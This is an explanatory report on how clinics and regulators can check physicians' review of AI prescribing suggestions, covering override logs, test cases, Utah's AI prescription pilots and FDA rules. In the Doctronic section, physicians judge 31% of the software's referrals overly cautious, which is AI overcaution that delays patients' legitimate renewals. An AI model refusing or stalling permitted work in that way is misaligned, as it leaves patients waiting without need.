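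The share of alerts that drew comments did not help find faulty rules. Of the 20 rules with the highest share, 8 were broken or needed improvement, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. When the researchers ranked rules by the share of comments containing words and punctuation that suggested irritation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. A machine-learning classifier found 17 but took much more work to prepare. Partners now emails all comments from the previous 24 hours to the team that maintains the alerts, with the irritated ones highlighted.

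The 75 faulty rules made up more than a quarter of the 282 active rules, and the true share may be higher because the researchers did not examine rules with few comments. An AI suggestion can fail in the same ways if the software treats a text result as missing or confuses eye drops with tablets. A review screen should therefore include a "report a fault" button next to the comment box.

Outdated data can also cause errors that nobody complains about. Noori and colleagues logged an intensive care model in Bern, Switzerland, that predicts circulatory failure. Even among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, the model's average risk score was 0.18 when the latest blood test was under 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who are doing well. Bedside staff would have seen only a reassuring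 score. A clinic can look for the same fault by sorting suggestions by the age of the data behind them and having someone check a sample of those based on the oldest data.

### Repeated edits and jumps after an update

If several physicians keep making the same change, the software probably has a wrong default. Suppose the software suggests gabapentin three times a day for 60 patients with weak kidneys, and nine physicians change 45 of those suggestions to twice a day. The developer should correct the dosing rule, because physicians will eventually miss a wrong suggestion. If a single physician makes all 45 changes, they may reflect a personal preference. To find these patterns, the clinic can group modifications by drug, field, old value and new value, then count how many physicians made each one.

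Updates are another common source of faults. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that alerts at many organizations had broken after system upgrades or changes to the codes for drugs and tests. A clinic should compare rejections and modifications before and after every update, including updates to the drug database. Small clinics will need longer to collect enough data, because a rise from 6 to 10 rejections per 200 suggestions could easily be chance, while a rise from 30 to 50 per 1,000 probably is not.

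A rise in approvals is harder to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 12% of AI-drafted replies to patients before developers refined the model's instructions and 20% afterward. The drafts probably improved, but more fluent drafts with the same errors could have produced a similar increase.

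Acceptance can also drift without any obvious cause. In the Taiwanese test of MedGuard by Liu and colleagues, physicians' acceptance of proposed diagnoses fell from 72% to 51% of flagged prescriptions during 2023. A cumulative sum chart can detect such drift by adding up small departures from the expected rate, so a lasting change becomes visible even when no single week looks unusual. These charts can also raise false alarms. Noori's team used one to track whether the Bern model was less accurate for women than for men, and the chart briefly crossed the warning line in February 2026, probably because some periods included very few patients.

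### Unusual reviewers and late-shift approvals

Reviewers can differ widely without any of them being careless. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words each physician changed in AI-drafted notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explained some of this range. The typical ear, nose and throat note had 34.4% of its words changed, compared with 8.3% for the typical family practice note. A clinic should therefore compare reviewers only with colleagues who see similar patients and suggestions.

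A reviewer whose decisions are unusual is not necessarily worse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor and colleagues checked whether physicians whose own doses were far from the group's average were more likely to accept unsafe AI doses, and found no significant relationship. A physician who rejects four times as many suggestions as her colleagues may be overcautious, or she may be the only one checking kidney results, and someone has to review the cases to find out which.

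A physician who approves suggestions faster late in a shift may be tired, or she may have left the easy renewals until last. In the Vietnamese tetanus deployment, 39.8% of the model's night alerts had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with only 14.6% of its daytime alerts, so staff on different shifts were responding to different kinds of alerts. It is fairest to compare suggestions of the same type early and late in the queue. If first-time anticoagulants take a physician four minutes in the morning and one minute at 5 p.m., the clinic should shorten her queue and have a colleague recheck some of the late approvals.

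### What physicians' reasons can show

Reasons are useful only if the choices fit the decision. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the reasons that 10 US healthcare organizations offered clinicians for overriding interaction warnings in 2016. One organization offered 100 choices and two offered only three. Of the 177 reasons, 89, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant," had nothing to do with drug interactions, yet clinicians chose them almost 85,000 times. Some organizations used one list for every type of warning. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get past the screen.

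The most common type of reason was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, which clinicians gave nearly 800,000 times. Only one organization let them order the precaution from the warning, and only for a few interactions. Everywhere else, they had to remember to order it separately. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports similar promises for a blood pressure alert, where the most common reasons included "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient." A review gate can turn the promise into an order. If a physician approves lithium on condition that the patient has a blood test in a week, the screen should create the test order, and the log should record whether the test took place.

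Some clinicians also gave "defer to pharmacist" as their reason, although the system did not necessarily notify a pharmacist. A review screen avoids this gap if it requires a named recipient to accept the case.

Free-text comments can be valuable, as they were in Boston, or nearly worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of their overrides. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters such as "CCCC." Comments also need protection. Wright and colleagues left them out of their study partly because earlier work had found patient information and sometimes passwords in them.

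### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

Even a complete log with honest reasons cannot show how many errors a physician misses. Suppose two physicians each review 1,000 suggestions, 30 of which are wrong, and each rejects 30:

| | Dr. Adams | Dr. Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 24 | 6 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 6 | 24 |
| Wrong suggestions approved | 6 | 24 |
| Right suggestions approved | 964 | 946 |
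| **Agreement rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| **Detection rate** | **80%** | **20%** |

Dr. Brown lets four times as many wrong prescriptions reach patients, but the log contains only each physician's totals, which are 970 approvals and 30 rejections for both. The clinic does not know which suggestions belong in which row.

Rejections like Dr. Brown's do occur. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from their own, they rejected it 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. A developer who treated every rejection as an AI error would have changed many correct answers.

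The clinic can distinguish the two physicians' detection rates with test cases, which it knows to be wrong. If each physician receives 50 and performs as usual, Dr. Adams will catch about 40 and Dr. Brown about 10. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 67% to 89% for Dr. Adams and from 11% to 33% for Dr. Brown. The ranges are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

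If two physicians scored 8 and 2 on only 10 test cases each, their ranges would be 49% to 94% and 6% to 51%, which overlap slightly. Fifty cases each are also too few to detect smaller differences reliably. A clinic would need roughly 290 test cases per physician to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70%.

### Test cases in hospitals and airports

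US hospitals already use simulated unsafe orders to test their prescribing software. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a decade of results from 2,314 hospitals. Hospital staff enter fictional patients into their own record system, and a clinician orders drugs that would be dangerous for these patients and notes whether the software warns. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, so software that warns about everything cannot pass.

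The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018 the software caught 98.4% of orders that conflicted with an allergy but only 33.2% of those that conflicted with a diagnosis. The test measures the software's warnings, not the physician's attention, but its design would also suit a test of a review gate. A clinic should take its test cases from real errors, include some suggestions known to be right, and report each type of error separately. The gabapentin suggestion in the sample entry would make a good test case if the clinic attached it to a fictional patient with similar kidney function.

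Airports test their security officers by having X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the officer notices. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how the officer then sees a message that the image was false, or that she missed one.

Scores on test cases seem to reflect real detection ability. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied about 1.2 million projected images and 728 officers at a European airport. They compared officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers with higher scores were more likely to catch the smugglers. However, officers caught a larger share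 of the projected images than of the real items, so a physician's score on test cases may also overstate how often she catches real errors.

It took about 100 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. The example with Dr. Adams and Dr. Brown needed only 50 test cases because their abilities were much further apart than those of most officers. As average scores rose toward the maximum, the number of images needed grew to 189. Scores may have risen because officers got better at the task or because they learned to recognize the images. A clinic should therefore retire test cases that almost everyone catches.

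Test cases also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A fictional patient with no past visits or a strangely tidy record would be just as easy to spot. A physician who learned to recognize these patients could score well and still miss real errors.

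### Objections to test cases

The most serious objection is that a test prescription could reach a pharmacy. The software should mark each test case with a label that the reviewer cannot see, and the pharmacy link should block any prescription that carries it. Staff need to check that this works before the first test and after every update. Fictional patients add protection because nobody can collect the drug. Altering a real patient's data is too dangerous, since another clinician might open the chart and act on the false value.

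Test cases also take time from real patients. At four minutes per review and one test case every two days, each physician spends about two minutes a day on them. A physician who phones a colleague about a fictional patient spends longer, so the screen should reveal the test as soon as she tries to involve anyone else.

Some physicians will see the tests as deception, so the clinic should tell them beforehand that it uses test cases, how often, and what it does with the results, without identifying individual cases. The officers in Buser's study knew the airport was monitoring them this way. Advance notice may make physicians more careful, which is good as long as the tests continue. But a physician may also assume an alarming suggestion is "probably a test" and treat it casually. Revealing each test right after her decision, and never before, gives her a reason to treat every suggestion as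 real.

The log must also keep test cases apart from ordinary decisions, or the test cases will distort the rejection rates. Aaron and colleagues excluded alerts for test patients from their data for this reason.

### Blinded second review

In a blinded second review, another physician judges a sample of suggestions without knowing what the first physician decided. Because the suggestions are real, the review can correct a mistake if it happens soon enough to change the patient's treatment. The sample should mix approvals and rejections so that the second physician can't guess the first decision.

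Sampling approvals is a slow way to find missed errors. A random sample of 100 approvals from each physician would contain, on average, 0.6 wrong ones for Dr. Adams and 2.5 for Dr. Brown. Checking all their rejections is much quicker and would reveal a clear difference, because 24 of Dr. Adams's 30 were justified and only 6 of Dr. Brown's. But a physician whose rejections are all justified can still miss most errors. One who rejected only five suggestions, all of them wrong, would miss 25 of the 30 errors.

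Errors that both reviewers miss make the first reviewer look more careful than she is. Suppose there are 30 errors, and the record lacks the facts needed to recognize 10 of them. The second reviewer finds the other 20, of which the first reviewer had caught 16. The first reviewer's detection rate appears to be 80% (16 of 20), but it is 53% (16 of 30). Test cases and second reviews are therefore more useful together, since test cases provide enough errors to measure and second reviews show what kinds of errors the software makes in practice.

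### Two ways to misuse the log

If a developer used approved suggestions as examples of good prescribing when training the next model, the model would also learn the errors that physicians missed. Dr. Adams and Dr. Brown together approved 1,940 suggestions, 30 of which were wrong. That error rate, about 1.5%, is half the original, but the physicians mostly removed the obvious errors and left the plausible ones. If physicians then approve the same errors from the new model, each round of training could strengthen them.

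AI output can still contain made-up statements after physicians edit it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by AI and some by physicians. Senior doctors rated the edited summaries equal in overall quality but found slightly more made-up statements in those that began as AI drafts. Most of these were minor, but a similar error in a dose could be serious. Developers should train only on decisions that an independent expert has confirmed, and should keep test cases out of the training data.

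The other misuse is to punish physicians for their rejection rate. Dr. Adams and Dr. Brown have the same rate, so a penalty would treat them alike. If the clinic penalizes high rates, physicians can protect themselves by approving everything. If it sets a minimum, they can meet it by rejecting good suggestions, and patients will wait longer for their drugs.

Test scores are a fairer basis for judging a physician, but they also require many cases. European airports must retrain security officers who score below a minimum. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, and reaching it took an average of 214 images per officer. At one test case every two working days, a physician would need almost two years to see 214 cases. Until then, a low score is a good reason to review the missed cases with her, but not to penalize her.

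## When review can be reduced, as tested in Utah

A clinic faces a similar shortage of cases when it judges its software rather than its physicians. After a few months of good suggestions, someone will propose that physicians check fewer of them, and the clinic needs a rule to decide whether that is safe. Utah has written such rules for several companies. In its prescribing pilots, physicians first review every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. Later, they review prescriptions after the software has issued them, and eventually they check only a sample.

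Each pilot depends on an agreement between a company, the state's AI policy office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The division promises not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement that a prescriber hold a license, as long as the company keeps to the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement runs for up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice and can end it at any time for any reason.

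### Doctronic's three stages

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, the patient has to photograph the label or pill bottle. If the national pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician has to take over.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic, which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every renewal decision before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

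The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the software, but it sets no minimum rate of agreement. It also names no event that automatically restores full review. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate.

The office has since changed the condition for leaving the first stage. According to its FAQ, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office still has to approve each move. In January, Fortune (2026) had already described 250 reviews per medication category, so the change may have put an existing plan into writing.

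With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients is little more than one patient per drug. Under the original rule, renewals of blood pressure drugs alone could have ended advance review for the anticoagulant apixaban. Grouping the drugs reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the groups follow the classes in the original drug list, aspirin and apixaban would be in the same group, and 250 aspirin renewals would show very little about apixaban.

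### Nolla's stages for first-time prescriptions

Nolla Health's acne pilot, which covers first-time prescriptions and renewals, began on October 5, 2026. Under the office's *Agreement* with Nolla, the 12-month period starts on the day the company makes the software available to customers.

In the first stage, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. In the second, the software issues prescriptions and physicians review all of them each week. In the third, physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. To advance, Nolla needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed "hard stops," Utah's term for conditions, such as pregnancy, that require the software to stop and refer the patient to a physician.

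Press accounts describe a looser first stage. HealthDay mentions one physician, not two, and reports advance review for the first 100 patients and weekly review for the next 400. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying the second group is about 500. The state's FAQ refers only to "hundreds of cases," which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. A summary of the agreement by the law firm Holland & Knight confirms the two physicians and the 95% threshold.

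Nolla's service also returns to full physician review, and independent prescribing pauses, as soon as the company reports a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach to the state. The company must report these within 24 hours.

Legion Health's pilot has stricter numerical thresholds, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
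|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First-time and repeat acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | Every first-stage prescription, by two physicians |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Every second-stage prescription, weekly |
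| Long-term check | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement required | No number | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Nolla starts new drugs, which is usually a higher-risk task, but it has the lowest numerical threshold, probably because acne creams carry so little risk.

### Exclusions and reports

Utah controls risk mainly by excluding certain drugs and patients from the pilots. The office says it is less willing to test a use when the harm from a wrong answer would be more severe and harder to undo. No pilot may prescribe controlled substances. Legion's software also may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must refer a patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania. Nolla's software must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

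Doctronic's monthly reports must give how many renewals the software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for both. They also include excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must separately report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. Counting denials is useful because a service could otherwise look safe by turning away nearly everyone. But the reports don't have to include a detection rate.

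### Doctronic's first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

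For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| Software's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Considered it overly cautious | 87 |

Physicians agreed with about 85% of the software's decisions overall. Most disagreements were about excessive caution, which delays a renewal but is unlikely to cause poisoning. The 65 renewals that needed more information are more worrying.

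Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the software's recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When one asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered renewal appropriate based on the information the software had gathered.

The method could only raise the figure, which went from 91% to 97%, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected. She overruled about two-thirds of those objections, but nobody had a chance to overrule an approval. A blinded second review of both approvals and objections would have been fairer.

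Whether a company advances could depend on which of the two figures is used. Doctronic has no numerical threshold, but 97% would meet Nolla's 95% requirement and 91% would not. Neither would meet Legion's. An agreement that sets a threshold should therefore also state whose opinion counts when physicians disagree.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither article gives the number of cases. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an observed rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 84% to 95%. With 300, the range would be roughly 87% to 94%.

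The results also fall short of what Doctronic's application might have led the state to expect. The application cited a study, which the company's founders helped write, of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason to measure agreement on the exact task the software will perform.

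Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had considered it too cautious. This may spare patients unnecessary waits. But it also changes the software, so physicians' agreement with the cautious version is weak evidence about a more permissive one.

### What a run without serious harm proves

Suppose the first 100 patients come to no serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 100 patients. Statisticians call 3% the 95% upper limit, and dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a quick estimate of it:

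| Patients without a serious event | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For an acne cream, 100 patients treated without incident may be enough to justify the next step, since serious harm is already unlikely. An upper limit of 1.2% on the rate of serious events is not very reassuring for an anticoagulant, because if the service renewed 10,000 such prescriptions a year, the result would be compatible with up to about 120 serious events.

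Even these limits work only if Doctronic learns of the harm. It has to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware," but a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the service. A stage can also reach its 250th prescription before most patients have finished their tablets, because a renewal can last 90 days.

An absence of harm in the first stage also does not show what would have happened without physicians, because they approve those prescriptions before patients receive them. The state has to answer that question before the second stage, and the relevant evidence is the number of unsafe renewals the software proposed, including those a reviewer stopped.

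About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and its software above "minor-to-moderate risk." These early signs are encouraging, but the ratings came from the company and covered only the errors that its physicians noticed. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

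### What an agreement threshold proves

Agreement in 95 of 100 cases would just meet Nolla's threshold, but it is compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 89% to 98%, so chance can determine whether a company advances. Software with a true rate of 92% would agree in 95 or more cases about 18% of the time. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla measured agreement of more than 96% in its own tests. If the true rate were exactly 96%, Nolla would still fail a 100-case test about one time in five.

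Legion's first threshold is more demanding partly because it uses more cases. For the agreement rate to exceed 98%, physicians have to agree with at least 246 of 250 decisions. Agreement on 246 would put the true rate between about 96% and 99.5%.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A service would score 96% whether physicians preferred a different strength of acne gel in 4 of 100 cases or found that it had missed 4 pregnancies. Nolla's second condition, no missed referrals, addresses this problem and is probably the more valuable of the two conditions.

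How much that condition proves depends on how many patients needed a referral. If only 5 of the first 100 did and the software caught all 5, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that upper limit below 5%. Few pregnant patients may request an acne cream in the first months, so fictional test cases are the practical way to reach 59.

The final stage is even worse at finding rare errors. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month, five of them are wrong, and physicians notice half of the wrong ones they see. The chance of catching at least one error in a month is about 23% with a 10% sample and 12% with a 5% sample. Even with the 10% sample, a company would need more than four months on average to catch its first error, and by then more than 20 patients would have received a wrong renewal. Sampling works better for detecting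 a sudden rise in errors, or for a group of drugs that the clinic checks more often.

### Agreement from reviewers who have seen the answer

The calculations so far count each agreement as a reliable sign that the software was right. But because of automation bias, careless review can produce a better score than careful review.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and two groups of physicians review the same set. Both groups reject 2% of the correct suggestions, but they differ in how many errors they catch:

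| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 19 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| **Agreement rate** | **94.1%** | **96.1%** |
| Meets a 95% threshold | No | Yes |
| Wrong suggestions approved | 10 | 30 |

The software is identical in both columns, but it fails when the physicians catch its errors and passes when they miss most of them. A threshold like this therefore also needs a minimum rate at which physicians detect errors.

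Nolla's requirement of two approvals would help if the physicians missed errors independently of each other. Two careless reviewers would then catch 32 of the 50 errors between them. The share of suggestions that both approved would fall to 93%, and the software would fail.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as with each other. This is a sensible standard, because physicians often disagree about reasonable treatment and nobody should expect software to match all of them. But two physicians who have seen the same recommendation may agree with each other because of it. The comparison would be much stronger if the reviewers had decided without seeing the recommendation.

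Another concern is that Doctronic's own physicians produced the results that must satisfy the state before the company can advance. There is no sign that they favored the company in their judgments, and they questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. Still, a physician may find it uncomfortable to keep rejecting recommendations from her employer's product, and the company decides how to train her and what she sees.

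Utah has started to address this. The slides list an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, and the Nolla agreement allows the company to share case data with auditors the office has vetted. The auditors receive the data without patients' identities, which protects privacy but prevents them from looking for a kidney test the software never saw.

### Information that the reviewers lacked

Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals on the information the software had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, describes what that information can leave out. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show a recent kidney test, a fall in blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The patient may not mention these things or may not know about them.

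The office considered three options: requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's medical record or arrange a free telehealth appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of these, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommended encouraging patients and having the software record the reason whenever one declined.

The memorandum's main argument is that ordinary care often works with incomplete records too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and clinicians in busy practices may approve renewals with little individual review. A strict requirement could also shut out patients who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. This is a reasonable defense of access, but the memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

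The office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most. This is harder to accept, because the memorandum gives metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney results are relevant. It also proposes laboratory checks for several other drugs on the list.

Those proposals are the most useful part of the document for someone writing review rules:

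- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel:** The software asks about bleeding, signs of a brain hemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures before every refill. Any "yes" sends the request to a physician. The first refill lasts 30 days, the patient sees a physician at about day 90, and a physician reviews the treatment twice a year after that. Current laboratory results must be on file.
- **Prednisone and similar steroids:** The software may not renew a short course on its own. Patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
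- **Chlorthalidone, a diuretic:** The record must contain a basic blood chemistry test within 30 days of the first refill, and the patient sees a physician at day 90.
- **Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug:** Doctronic removes it from the list.

According to the FAQ, Doctronic has removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets. The other rules require physician review on a schedule instead of at every renewal. This is a better way to reduce review than random sampling because the remaining reviews happen when the patient's condition is most likely to have changed.

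### The dispute with the licensing board

Doctronic's agreement called for sharing performance results with the state medical board. But the board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that its members learned of the pilot from news reports of its January launch. In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, watch for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works.

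The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined to suspend the Doctronic pilot, noting that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes, a large share of which the pilot adopted.

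The state's first point is a good response to the demand for immediate suspension, since a physician reviewed the software's decisions before they reached any patient. But it does not apply to the board's strongest argument, which was always about the later stages, when no physician will do this. The company told AP in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged it to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight and keep AI within established standards of medical practice. Taken strictly, that position would rule out Utah's second stage whatever the results of the first. The state, by contrast, promises in its FAQ that pilots will leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule."

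Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned in a commentary described by TechTarget that once people accept an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it first received. Both companies have discussed expanding their services. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, and Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company is exploring birth control. Utah's agreements limit each company to the service in its proposal, and the office must approve any amendment in writing. These limits are a safeguard as long as the office treats a major expansion as a new pilot and starts again with full review.

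The dispute changed how Utah supervises its pilots. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. Nolla met with the board before launching, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This partly solves the problem of a company evaluating its own work.

### Doctronic after October 2026

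Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The state's FAQ already covers the pilots that began that month, but it does not announce an extension for Doctronic or a move to the second stage. According to the FAQ, the office decides on any continuation. The last clear report of the pilot's stage came from AP in July, when physicians were reviewing every refill.

The low number of requests makes a broad move to the second stage unlikely in any case. Nonalgorithmic reported company data showing fewer than 600 completed requests from January through September. That might have been enough to advance under the original rule, which required 250 in total. The new rule requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and at most two groups could have reached that number. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If each were a group with an equal share of requests, it would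 take almost three years at that rate for all of them to qualify. The pilot cannot last longer than that, even with both extensions.

Some groups may therefore never leave full review. That is reasonable, because if an anticoagulant has too few renewals to show whether the service handles it safely, reviewing them all takes little physician time.

### A stricter rule for reducing review

A clinic can keep Utah's three stages and ask for better evidence at each step. A rule for one group of similar drugs might read:

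Physicians may stop reviewing renewals in advance once they have reviewed at least 300 in this group, recording their own decision on each before seeing the software's. Physicians with no stake in the software must also have checked a random sample of the approvals against the full medical record and found none unsafe. Finally, the software must have been given at least 59 test patients who needed a physician and referred all of them. Physicians still review first-time drugs and large dose increases in advance.

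A sample of 300 cases is a starting point. If independent reviewers checked all 300 and found nothing unsafe, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe suggestions would be about 1%. A smaller sample gives a higher limit. For drugs that can kill, the clinic should ask for far more cases or keep reviewing suggestions in advance.

The rule for returning to full review matters just as much. Nolla's is a good model, but it applies only after a severe event or a system failure, when a patient may already have been harmed. A clinic should also return a group to full review when the software misses a single required referral or when independent reviewers find an unsafe renewal in the monthly sample. A new version of the prescribing model should restart the count from zero.

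## Legal duties and liability of the reviewing physician

Utah relaxes some state rules for the companies in its pilots but does not change the licensing standards for the physicians involved, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A physician who approves an AI suggestion therefore risks her license much as if she had written the prescription herself. Rules on medical software affect what she can see and do during the review. Malpractice and product liability law determine who pays if the patient is harmed.

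### When US law treats the software as a medical device

A US law of December 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from the law itself, and software has to meet all of them:

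1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

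The first condition excludes some prescribing software even if a physician approves every dose. The FDA treats a single blood sugar result as medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that proposes insulin doses from those readings is a device.

The third condition is hard to meet for software that proposes a single prescription. The FDA accepts a ranked list of treatments, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." If only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software that suggests only apixaban might not qualify for this exception, because another anticoagulant would often suit the same patient. Showing several drugs would fit the guidance better, although the physicians in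 Sivaraman's study did no better with several options than with one.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software. The output should also show relevant patient information, including missing or unexpected values. A good review screen would include much of this even without the FDA's recommendation.

Urgent decisions fail the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Treating a new clot in the lung almost certainly counts and renewing a routine blood pressure prescription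 almost certainly does not, but many cases fall between these two.

The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, so a product could keep it even if most physicians approved suggestions without reading them. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but it sets no minimum rate at which physicians must catch errors. Exempt software also reaches clinics without FDA review, which makes the physician's check more important.

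### AI renewals and the bill to let AI prescribe

The exemption covers only software that advises health professionals. The FDA regards software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A service that renews prescriptions before any physician has looked at them probably falls outside the exemption too, since it does not advise a professional.

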